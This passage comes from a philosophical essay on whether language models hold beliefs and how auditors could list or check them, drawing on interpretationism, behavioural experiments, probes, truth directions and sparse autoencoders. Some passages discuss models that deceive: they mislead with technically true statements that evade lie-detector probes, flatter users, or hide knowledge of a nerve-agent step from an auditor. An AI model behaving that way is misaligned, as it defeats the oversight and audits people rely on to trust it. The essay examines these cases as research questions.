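Observing more behaviour helps us choose between interpretations. Suppose the assistant also gives the garden's opening hours and suggests a hotel nearby. An assistant that wanted to keep the customer away might do this too, if it also wanted to seem helpful until the train had left. But each extra assumption like this makes the hostile interpretation longer without improving its predictions, and at some point we can reasonably drop it.

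The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other, so nobody can apply one definition without using the other. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) quote his definitions in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

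### Do invented names need an inventor?

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to answer people who think language models are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs of their own. On the library view, whatever a model produces gets its meaning from the human text it was trained on. Models also write new sentences, which is an obvious difficulty for this view, but Lederman and Mahowald think it can account for them. They imagine a simple program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data. "Plato was born in 1564" is false and perhaps new, but it is meaningful because the name and the form of the sentence both come from things people wrote.

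They find invented names harder to explain this way. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nothing in the training data used it for him, so GPT-4 can't have inherited that reference.

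Could the reference come from some other human being? Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But a base model, which has had no such training, could probably do the task too.
- The developers. But a team might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and the name would refer to Robespierre just as well.
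- The person who wrote the prompt. But a random text generator could have produced the same prompt by chance.
- The reader. But suppose that frogs evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rained. A listener could learn the forecast from them, and the croak still wouldn't mean rain.

If the model has intentions, the puzzle goes away, because on a standard theory someone introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular person. Under interpretationism, a model can have intentions without being conscious, if they help explain what it does. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

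The argument will not persuade Hattangadi and Schoubye, who deny that a model's words mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a milder position, on which most of a model's text is meaningful but invented names like this one refer to nobody. It is also unclear when "Marion Starlight" came to stand for Robespierre. A researcher could rerun the conversation many times from the point where the name first appears. If the later descriptions always fitted Robespierre, that would support the claim that the model intended to refer to him. If they sometimes fitted Danton or Marat, the name did not yet refer to a particular person when the model introduced it.

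### Is there enough action to explain?

We interpret something by making sense of its actions, and a bare language model only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this rules out its having beliefs. If a person spent her whole life only sending and receiving messages, we would readily say that she had beliefs and desires. Many models now also do more than produce text. A coding agent breaks a large task into parts, writes a plan, edits files, runs tests and tries something else when they fail. It is natural to explain this by saying what the agent believes about the code and what it intends to do next.

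Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for hesitating. The agent's goals come from a user's prompt, each session starts without any memory of the last, and its tendencies are a patchwork produced by several kinds of training and instruction. The first reason seems weakest, since a builder also takes most of the day's goals from a client. The third is more serious, because it may mean no single set of goals explains the behaviour.

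They think instability may be the greatest threat. If a small change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to any one end. They suggest two replies. One is that each session has its own believer, with its own goals. The other is that the model has a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it by saying different things to different people.

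The second reply keeps the model rational but weakens the evidence about its beliefs. If a model outputs "Tokyo" to a user who plainly thinks that Koraku-en is in Tokyo, and its goal is to please, we can no longer infer from its answer where it thinks the garden is. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and ask for experiments on how consistent a model's behaviour remains as the prompts change.

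### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's September 2026 experiment does this for decisions that depend on a single unknown. In the kidney cases, the unknown was whether the patient had the disease. In the second domain, the model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third domain, social science experiments, the unknown was whether the average result would be higher under condition A than under condition B.

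Of the 16 outputs for each case, three were reports of probability, as a number, a range and a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve were decisions with explicit rules or stakes, which put the same choice in three ways. For example, the model might have to:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent;
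- accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not;
- decide about screening when a missed case costs four times as much as an unnecessary test.

An agent that maximises its expected score says yes to all three when it thinks the probability of disease is above 20 per cent. Smolin and Wilder used four such thresholds, from 5 to 33.3 per cent.

The single hidden number for each case, z, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief that the answer to the unknown is yes. For each yes-or-no decision j, they linked belief to choice as follows:

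logit Pr(the model says yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(z/(1 − z)). Each kind of decision has its own fixed αⱼ and βⱼ, estimated from the data. Together they determine a threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and βⱼ determines how sharply its behaviour changes there. If the threshold is 20 per cent and βⱼ is 2, a model with a degree of belief of 10 per cent will say yes about 16 per cent of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 40 per cent will say yes about 88 per cent of the time.

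The formula has to be this restrictive because a sufficiently complicated one could encode any behaviour in a single number, which would make the test meaningless. In this formula, a higher degree of belief must always make "yes" more likely, as it would for someone acting on a belief. When Smolin and Wilder allowed two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, their predictions hardly improved.

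After fitting the formula on some cases, they tested it on others. They inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. For highly capable models, these predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, a measure called concordance. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' outputs. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

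A harder test fitted the model's behaviour on two of the three ways of putting a choice, then predicted its behaviour on the third. Another used two domains to predict the third, and the hardest changed both at once. Predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. These tests come closest to what Dennett's recipe requires, because Smolin and Wilder had to predict an unfamiliar kind of decision by assuming that the model would respond sensibly to the stakes in the prompt. For capable models, that assumption worked.

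They also tested whether the belief changes as a model reasons. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage came before. Answers given after one passage still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same passage. So part of the belief seems to come from the weights and part to form during the reasoning, which matters for deciding who or what holds the belief.

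The experiment answers the objection about instability for decisions of this kind, but they are a narrow part of what models do. Every unknown had a yes-or-no answer, and each decision was separate from the others. Smolin and Wilder also chose the question and supplied the information in the prompt, so the beliefs they measured were judgments about a patient or player the model had just read about. Their results don't show that the model's stored beliefs about gardens, kings and chemical elements are as consistent.

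### Does belief come too cheaply?

DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many things. By its standards, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, a robot vacuum cleaner wants to find dust, and thermostats seem to have mental states too.

Lederman and Mahowald's three tests exclude some of these cases. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing new, because we have no independent way of telling when it wants this. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but describing it as a table of stock replies predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it does. An engineer's description of a thermostat is just as simple as talk of its beliefs, and it also predicts what will happen when a wire corrodes. A large language model is different because nobody can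 use the arithmetic of its weights, although it is perfectly accurate, to work out what the model will say about Koraku-en.

This reply makes belief depend partly on how good the other explanations of the model's behaviour are. If researchers found a short mechanical rule that predicted all of a model's answers about gardens, would the model stop having beliefs about gardens, just as ELIZA never had any? Lederman and Mahowald expect the mechanical account to remain about as unwieldy as a neuroscientific explanation of human action, and they expect the model to keep its beliefs for the same reason people keep theirs. Dennett could add that a pattern in a set of dots is still there after someone finds another way to describe the dots.

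DeVita's deeper complaint is that an explanation can fit a model's behaviour and still be wrong about what is happening inside the model. An interpretationist will reply that attributing a belief makes no claim about what happens inside, so the complaint assumes a different account of belief. DeVita would replace the concept of knowledge with that of a "K-state", in which a system matches a query against an "information base" and returns an answer. This avoids psychological vocabulary, but making an inventory would still require finding out what the information base contains.

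### When two interpretations fit

Davidson held that the evidence always allows more than one interpretation. If someone looks at emeralds and calls them blue, we can say that she means green by "blue" and is right, or that she means blue and is wrong. Davidson thought no fact about the world determines which interpretation is correct.

We face a similar choice with the two gardens. When a model says "Korakuen is in Tokyo", it may have a false belief about the garden in Okayama or a true one about Koishikawa Korakuen. We can usually find out which by asking the model what stands next to the garden. If it mentions the castle, that would suggest it means the garden in Okayama, while the Tokyo Dome stadium would suggest the one in Tokyo. But a model might mention the castle in one conversation and the stadium in another, and then neither interpretation would fit everything it says.

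Lewis called this sort of case an indeterminacy of compromise. No interpretation satisfies all the principles, and several balance them equally well. He accepted that this happens, but not that two different sets of beliefs could both fit perfectly. He said that a proof that they could would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. He admitted that this was a statement of faith by calling it his "credo". Dennett accepted more indeterminacy than Lewis did. He allowed that two interpretations might differ even in some of their predictions without any deeper fact to show which gave the person's real beliefs.

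Davidson compared choosing between interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which doesn't make temperature any less real. The comparison suggests that a list of a model's beliefs needs to state its interpretation. The entry "believes that Korakuen is in Tokyo" is no use unless the list says which garden the name refers to, just as a reading of 20 degrees is no use without the scale. Two auditors could produce lists that differed line by line and both be right, as long as each kept to one interpretation throughout. But if the model's own answers mix up the two gardens, no interpretation makes either auditor's entry exactly right.

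### When the believer isn't rational

The method assumes that the model is more or less rational, but Smolin and Wilder cite several studies in which models contradicted themselves, acted against their stated beliefs or broke the laws of probability. People do all of these things too. Lederman and Mahowald point out that beliefs and desires don't explain shivering or slips of the tongue, yet nobody concludes that people have no beliefs or desires. An interpretationist can accept a few lapses, but would say that a model had no beliefs at all if it gave wildly inconsistent answers to every question.

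It is harder to attribute beliefs to a model that contradicts itself than to one that makes things up. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. If it then says Lu's office is in Cambridge, we can still explain what it writes by saying it falsely believes that Lu teaches at Harvard.

Systematic lapses such as the reversal curse are harder to deal with because they are not noise. A rational agent who believed that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother would also believe that he is her son, so the principle of charity gives us no natural way to describe a system that can recall only the first. We can say that the system has the whole belief but can't always use it, or that it lacks the belief and its correct answer is mere recall. Both descriptions leave out something a developer would want to know.

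It can also be unclear whether a lapse is irrational. Weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. They may have failed to see that the choices were equivalent. Or, as Smolin and Wilder note, they may have disliked taking risks, in which case their goals differed from the ones the experimenters had assumed. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, but the weaker models' answers are consistent with two different combinations of beliefs and desires.

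### From an interpretation to a list

As the assistant's booking showed, an interpretationist's inventory would have to list the model's goals alongside its beliefs, and correcting one entry could mean revising others. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, came to think that he had stated the problem too individualistically, by asking about Karl without considering others of his kind. On that view, a language model's entries would also depend on others of its kind, and it isn't obvious whether those are copies of the same model, models from other companies, or the people whose writing it learned from.

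The length of the list is less of a problem on this account. A good interpretation has to be much shorter than the behaviour it explains, so it can state a limited number of beliefs and derive the rest from the rule that a rational agent accepts what plainly follows from them. If all the best interpretations agree on whether an entry belongs on the list, there is a fact about whether it does. They probably agree about Paris being the capital of France, but not about the location of the garden, which the model places beside both the castle and the stadium.

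The account is strongest when it comes to checking beliefs. Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from some of a model's outputs and tested it on others, so they didn't have to rely on the model repeating itself. An auditor could do the same for a single fact. It would be important to fix the model's goal, as their prompts did by stating the stakes, because the model's choices reveal its belief once the goal is known.

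But this assumes that the model adopts the goal in the prompt. If an auditor asks for a step in making a nerve agent and the model gets it wrong, the model may be trying to answer without knowing the step, or it may know the step and be trying to hide it. Both interpretations predict a wrong answer, so the auditor can tell them apart only by finding another task in which the model would use the knowledge without realising that this revealed it, or by finding evidence of the knowledge inside the network.

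## What if beliefs are representations stored inside the model?

On the representationalist account, an auditor who looks inside the network is looking for the belief itself. A model that hides a step in making a nerve agent contains a representation of that step, which a model that never learned the step lacks. A developer can read every weight and activation of its own model, but still has to work out which of those numbers make up a belief and what the belief is about.

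### Fodor and the belief box

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this account its best-known form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that people think in a mental language, Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, his theory of belief is that someone believes that p if and only if their "belief box" contains a mental representation that means that p.

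The belief box stands for a role, and nobody expects to find it in one place. A sentence is in it if the thinker reasons from that sentence and combines it with desires when deciding what to do. The sentence "I am in Okayama" might be in a tourist's desire box on Monday and in her belief box on Tuesday, after she arrives.

Mentalese sentences have parts that carry meaning. The sentence for "Koraku-en is in Okayama" would contain a word for the garden, and that word would also appear in the sentence for "Koraku-en has a pond". Representationalists needn't accept all of this. Some think we believe things by having mental maps, and Fodor allowed for images alongside sentences.

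In a well-known objection to this view, Dennett described a chess programmer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing stored in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Fodor answered by distinguishing representations from the rules for handling them. The program represents positions on the board, and it tends to move its queen early because of how it handles those representations. That tendency doesn't require a stored rule about queens, because the program never uses one.

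The answer protects the theory, but it limits what a list could tell us. A complete list of the sentences stored in that program would leave out what an opponent would most like to know. Fodor also excluded tacit beliefs, such as the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter, until they play a part in someone's thinking.

### What makes a state about Okayama?

Chalmers explains that most theories of what an internal state represents appeal to information, to use, or to both. On the information view, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined this strictly: a state carries the information that p only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Others require only that the state make p more probable. On the use view, what a state represents depends on what it brings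 about. If amplifying some pattern of activations makes a model recommend hotels in Okayama, that is a reason to think the pattern represents Okayama.

If a pattern inside a model represents whatever it correlates with, it is hard to explain how it could ever be mistaken. Suppose a pattern appears whenever a text is about Koraku-en, and occasionally when a text is about Koishikawa Korakuen in Tokyo. We could say that it represents Koraku-en and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "one garden or the other" and is always right. The correlation fits the second description better. Teleological theories support the first, because they define what a state represents by what it is for. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and these states represent flies because they helped toads catch them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the same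 role as evolution, because it selects weights for how well they reduce prediction errors. But the errors are in predicting tokens, so someone could still ask whether training gave the pattern the function of tracking a garden or a name.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding uses three criteria for finding representations in language models: a representation must carry information, the model must use that information, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, on the grounds that calling a failure a "misrepresentation" doesn't by itself explain it. This makes little difference in practice, because anything that meets the first two criteria can usually be wrong, and researchers deliberately make it wrong when they test whether the model uses it.

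### Four requirements for a belief

A model can represent a garden without believing anything about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look specifically for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They set four requirements for such a tag.

- Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, most of the sentences tagged as true are true.
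- Coherence: the tags fit together. If "Koraku-en is in Okayama" has the tag for true, its denial has the tag for false, a rewording has the same tag as the original, and the tags extend to combinations with "and" or "or".
- Uniformity: one method of reading the tags works across subjects, from gardens to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the tags. Suppose a prompt describes leaving the house in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably using the tag.

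A representation can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. They have to be applied together because a representation can easily meet any one of them by accident. On any set of uncontroversial facts, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online", so a probe could be accurate while detecting the wrong property. What most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, so a representation of it could meet the coherence criterion without being the model's own belief. Use is hard to test because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs, and researchers don't generally know what a model is trying to do.

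Uniformity is an odd requirement for a theory of belief because it is there partly to help researchers. A model might track truth in different ways for different subjects, so that no single probe could read it across all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but they think it wouldn't be useful to call its states a representation of truth. They also expect this judgment to change as the tools improve.

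### The Othello board

The clearest success of this approach comes from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. The model learned to predict mostly legal moves. Li and colleagues then recorded its activations and trained probes to predict from them whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

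This didn't show that the model itself kept track of the board. Its activations might have held only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to compute the position from them. So Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe gave a different reading for one square. The model then predicted moves that fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

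"There is a black disc on e4" is a whole proposition, and something in the network both carried that information and affected the next move. This is about as close as anyone has come to finding an item in a belief box. But the example covers only a game board, where each square has three possible states and the researchers knew the right answer for all of them. The representations also lasted only as long as the game. In the terms used earlier, these were occurrent beliefs, and the weights held the means of forming them.

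The result also depends on which concepts a probe is trained to detect. Later work by Nanda and colleagues found that probes for black and white performed very differently from probes for "mine" and "yours". An auditor who starts with the wrong pair of concepts could conclude that a model represents much less than it does. A 2025 study by Yuan and Søgaard, cited in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, found that the main findings hold in other models. But Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that models can pass the usual tests even when their internal representation of a game or a set of streets is less coherent than the scores suggest.

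In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues extended the method to ordinary language, reading propositions such as "the key is in the chest" from the activations of a model processing a short description of a scene. Feng and colleagues (2024) read propositions in pieces. One probe finds names in the text, another finds countries, and a third detects which name goes with which country. The third probe works because the model gives items that belong together matching values in a particular part of its activations. Together, the probes can produce "Greg lives in Italy" without anyone training a probe for that sentence. These propositions are built from reusable parts, as in Mentalese, but someone still has to decide in advance to look for people and countries.

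Other representations look more like maps. Gurnee and Tegmark trained simple probes to read the positions of places from the activations of Llama-2-70b, and these positions roughly reproduced a map of the world. If Koraku-en has a place on that map, the same few numbers put it west of Tokyo, in Japan and far from the Eiffel Tower. The network stores none of these facts separately, so it is unclear which of them should go on the list.

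### Truth directions

A model's activations at one point in a text are a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A truth direction is a line through this space along which true sentences lie towards one end and false ones towards the other. If a model has one, a single probe could detect whether the model represents any given sentence as true or false.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) seemed to have found such representations. They trained probes on true and false statements about five subjects, such as animals and cities, and the probes did well on a sixth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on scientific statements with and without "not". The probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of the ordinary statements correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per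 cent of the negated ones, where guessing would have scored about 50. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the ordinary scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies. These probes scored 53 to 60 per cent on the negated scientific statements.

*Truth is Universal* (2024), by Bürger and colleagues, offers an explanation. They found that models separate true from false along two directions. One, g, depends only on whether the sentence is true. The other, p, also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Roughly, the activation for a sentence is

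m + t·g + t·s·p

where m is an average, t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one.

| Sentence | True? | Along g | Along p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koraku-en is in Okayama | Yes | + | + |
| Koraku-en is in Tokyo | No | − | − |
| Koraku-en is not in Tokyo | Yes | + | − |
| Koraku-en is not in Okayama | No | − | + |

In affirmative sentences the two directions always agree, so a probe trained only on these cannot separate them and may learn their sum, g + p. Negated sentences vary along g − p, so the probe gives them a score of t(g + p)·(g − p) = t(|g|² − |p|²). If p is longer than g, the probe misclassifies every negated sentence, which would explain scores worse than guessing.

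A detector that uses both directions classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy. In more realistic scenarios, it was 95 per cent accurate at detecting a model's lies, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary probe. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They couldn't rule out that g is a mixture of other features, in which case it might fail on kinds of text they hadn't tested, such as French.

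There is also some evidence that models use these directions. Marks and Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, asked a model whether statements were true while shifting its activations from the true side to the false side, and the shift changed its answers. But the task was to judge truth, so the result doesn't show that a model uses the same direction for other tasks, such as planning an itinerary.

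*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. The two directions were not exactly opposite, as they would have been if falsity were simply the opposite of truth, and they were less opposed in the probe that generalised better. A model could therefore treat some sentences as neither true nor false.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a tourist wants to visit the famous Korakuen garden in Okayama, and an assistant that knows this outputs "Korakuen is a short walk from Tokyo Dome". The statement is true of the Korakuen garden in Tokyo, so a probe for falsehood would not detect the deception.

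Unlike most methods, truth directions apply to whole propositions, but as with other probes, someone has to supply the sentence first.

### Tracing and editing one fact

If a model has a stored belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, we should be able to find that belief and change it. Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to do this with a method called causal tracing, which Chalmers describes as having three steps.

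1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record its activations as it outputs "Paris".
2. Run it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" scrambled, so that it no longer outputs "Paris".
3. Repeat the scrambled run many times, each time restoring the original activations at one place, and see which places bring "Paris" back.

Restoring the last layer works, as expected, since the answer comes from there. More surprisingly, restoring certain activations in the middle layers also works. Researchers then adjusted the weights at such a layer until the model output "Rome" instead. The altered model also told people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower, so the change had affected more than the sentence they had targeted.

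*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) had already proposed a sensible test: editing one belief should change the beliefs it entails and leave unrelated ones alone. The Eiffel Tower edit passes only in part. A model edited to put the tower in Rome doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", a failure that resembles the reversal curse. Edits can also depend on the word used, so "cheese" and "fromage" must be edited separately. These edits look more like changing what the model recalls when it reads a certain name than like replacing a sentence in Mentalese.

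Tracing comes closer than the other methods to finding a stored belief, because it leads to particular weights. But someone has to specify each fact first and then do a separate set of runs for it. In his 2025 assessment, Chalmers concluded that the method could log propositions specified beforehand but had not revealed robust representations of them.

### Millions of features

Sparse autoencoders come closest to working without a list of questions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's activations in terms of a large set of features, using only a few at a time:

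x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the direction for one feature, and nearly all of the f's are zero. The autoencoder learns the features without being given a list of them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to work out what it stands for.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, about 100 of which were active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. Others corresponded to Rwanda, neuroscience and Rosalind Franklin. Just over half of London's boroughs had their own feature.

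This is a kind of inventory, but mostly of concepts. We couldn't tell from a log of active concepts whether the model placed Koraku-en in Tokyo or denied that it was there. Some features aren't concepts. One was active when Claude was being sycophantic, and people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy. The interpretations are also uncertain, because Claude did much of the interpreting and the Golden Gate feature sometimes responded to other bridges.

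Chalmers thinks that a few features may stand for propositions but rules out a separate feature for every proposition. He suggests combining features with something like the binding probes of Feng and colleagues, to show which concepts belong together. Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic developed in 2025, replaces parts of a model with simpler components that imitate them. Researchers can then follow how one feature brings about another, for example when a model writing a couplet prepares for the rhyme at the end. This helps to show what a feature does, but researchers still need a way to get from connected features to a sentence that the model believes.

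### Sixteen beliefs in one small network

Perhaps the sentences are hard to find because the model doesn't contain any. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, people have no beliefs.

We ordinarily assume that beliefs have contents, that they cause things, and that they are "functionally discrete", meaning that someone can gain, lose or act on one belief without the others being involved. Ramsey, Stich and Garon began with these assumptions, which they called propositional modularity. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, and either fact would show that the butler's alibi is false.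 When Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is an answer to which fact he reasoned from.

Some models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts involved, so an engineer can delete "cats have paws" without changing anything else. Ramsey and colleagues built a network that didn't fit, called Network A. It took in a sentence coded as 16 ones and zeros, passed it through four hidden units, and produced a single number, where values near 1 meant "true" and values near 0 meant "false". They trained it on 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until it scored every true one above 0.9 and every false one below 0.1. It also gave sensible answers to some sentences that were not in its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

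Everything the network learned is held in 73 numbers: 68 weights and five biases, which are added at each unit. We can't find one number that stores "Dogs have fur" because different sentences use many of the same weights. The code for "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, and "Cats have fur" switches on six of those eight. The first two inputs are on for every sentence, two others are on for every sentence about dogs, and everything passes through the same four hidden units. Changing almost any weight therefore alters the calculation for several sentences.

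Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Adding a proposition to a semantic network means adding one node, but Networks A and B differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the new belief. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, as could any number of others, but Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing that the weights of these networks had in common. They concluded that if human memory is like this, beliefs will turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was made of.

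They considered two things in the network that the beliefs might be. One was the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network processes a sentence, but that pattern lasts only a moment, so it can't be a stored belief. The other was the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. But the same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions, so we can't say that one was active while another was inactive, as we can with Clouseau's two beliefs.

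Ramsey and colleagues' argument applies only if such networks are the right account of how a mind works, rather than a description of the hardware that a more orderly system runs on. They also conceded that a hidden, discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

### Have large models answered the argument?

Researchers have largely found such representations for occurrent beliefs. In the Othello experiment, they found states with definite contents and changed them one at a time, and the model's next moves changed accordingly. We can also ask of a language model which belief led it to a conclusion, as we did with Clouseau. Researchers could overwrite the activations that represent the hotel as closed, see whether the model still concludes that the butler is lying, and then do the same for the train. Continuous numbers can represent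 discrete distinctions, as they did for the squares on the Othello board, although *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that there is a fundamental mismatch between discrete propositions and the continuous vectors that models process.

Stored beliefs are the harder case, and they would make up most of an inventory. Fact editing seems to show that a model, like Henry, can lose one belief and keep the rest. But a successful edit shows only that we can change one answer separately, not that the answer came from a separate item. In Network B's code, for example, the ninth and tenth inputs are off for all of the original 16 sentences and on for "Fish have eggs". An engineer could adjust the eight weights leading from those inputs until the network rejected that sentence, and its other 16 answers would stay exactly the same. Yet the network would also use those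 weights for "Dogs have eggs", so they belong to the idea of having eggs, and no sentence about fish is stored there.

Ramsey and colleagues also said that networks with the same belief would have nothing in common. That now looks too strong, since models from different companies separate true sentences from false ones in a similar way. But nobody has shown that these models also share a way of storing a particular fact, such as that dogs have fur.

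### Belief or acceptance?

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises a different worry. A tour guide may believe that the walk from Okayama station to Koraku-en takes 25 minutes and plan on 25 on a free afternoon, but plan on 40 when her group has a train to catch. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's terms, she accepts the longer time, which means she treats it as good enough to act on without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one situation to another, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake.

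Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. An accepted claim guides what a system does, has to fit with other claims to some extent, and can concern any subject, so it may meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements as well as a belief does. A model writing a story that places Koraku-en in Tokyo might tag "Koraku-en is in Tokyo" as true for as long as the story lasts. A probe that read the tag would not show whether the model believed the claim or had only accepted it for the story.

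The best reply is to vary the situation and use the probe in each version. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) does half of this. It tests probes on a hypothesis that follows either an affirmed or a negated premise, to see whether the readings change coherently. The other half would be to keep the evidence the same and change the stakes, as Smolin and Wilder did with their patients. The reading for "this patient has kidney disease" behaves like a belief if it changes when a new test result arrives but not when a missed case becomes four times as bad.

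This reply defends the use of probes but concedes much to Friedman and Duede, who want researchers to combine them with careful tests of behaviour in many settings. They also point out that designing the right data to separate belief from acceptance is a research task in itself. The reply doesn't address the view, held by some philosophers, that beliefs are fragmented, so that a person can believe one thing at work and another at home. If a model's beliefs are like that, they will vary with the situation just as acceptances do, and a changing reading won't show whether a probe has found a belief or an acceptance.

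### What a list of representations would contain

Of the three accounts, this one makes the strongest claim that beliefs are separable. If "Koraku-en is in Okayama" has its own place in the belief box, it can be listed regardless of what else the model believes or wants. Current methods don't support this claim for stored beliefs. They find concepts such as the garden, positions on something like a map, and a direction that marks sentences as true, and a researcher has to assemble the list entry from these.

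On this account, the list would at least be finite, because a model has a fixed number of weights and only what it explicitly represents counts. Nobody knows how long the list would be. An autoencoder with 34 million features still had no feature for nearly half of London's boroughs, and features stand only for concepts, which can combine into far more propositions.

Whether an entry belongs on the list should depend on what is in the network, not on how the question is worded. In practice the network doesn't fully settle this, because Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements are matters of degree and one of them depends partly on our tools. A model that handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately may also have two representations of Koraku-en's location, one activated by English prompts and the other by French prompts. The list would then need two entries, which might name different cities.

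The account offers a check that doesn't rely on the model's own answers, which the auditor needed when a model might be hiding something. But researchers have to train a truth probe on statements they know to be true or false and expect the model to get right. They can confirm that the probe works on capital cities and chemical elements, where asking the model would usually have been enough. When they apply it to the step in making a nerve agent, they have to assume that the same direction still represents truth.

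## What would turn a model's belief into knowledge?

On all three accounts of belief, a model can believe something false, but it can't know something false. Most philosophers think that knowledge takes more than true belief, because a belief can be true by luck. They have spent much of the past sixty years trying to say what rules out that luck.

A belief must be true to count as knowledge, and this requirement alone separates a list of what a model knows from a list of what it believes. Suppose a model correctly believes that a garden opens at eight, and the managers then change the opening time to nine. The model's weights and answers stay the same, but its belief is now false, and nobody could discover this by examining the model.

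### Justified true belief

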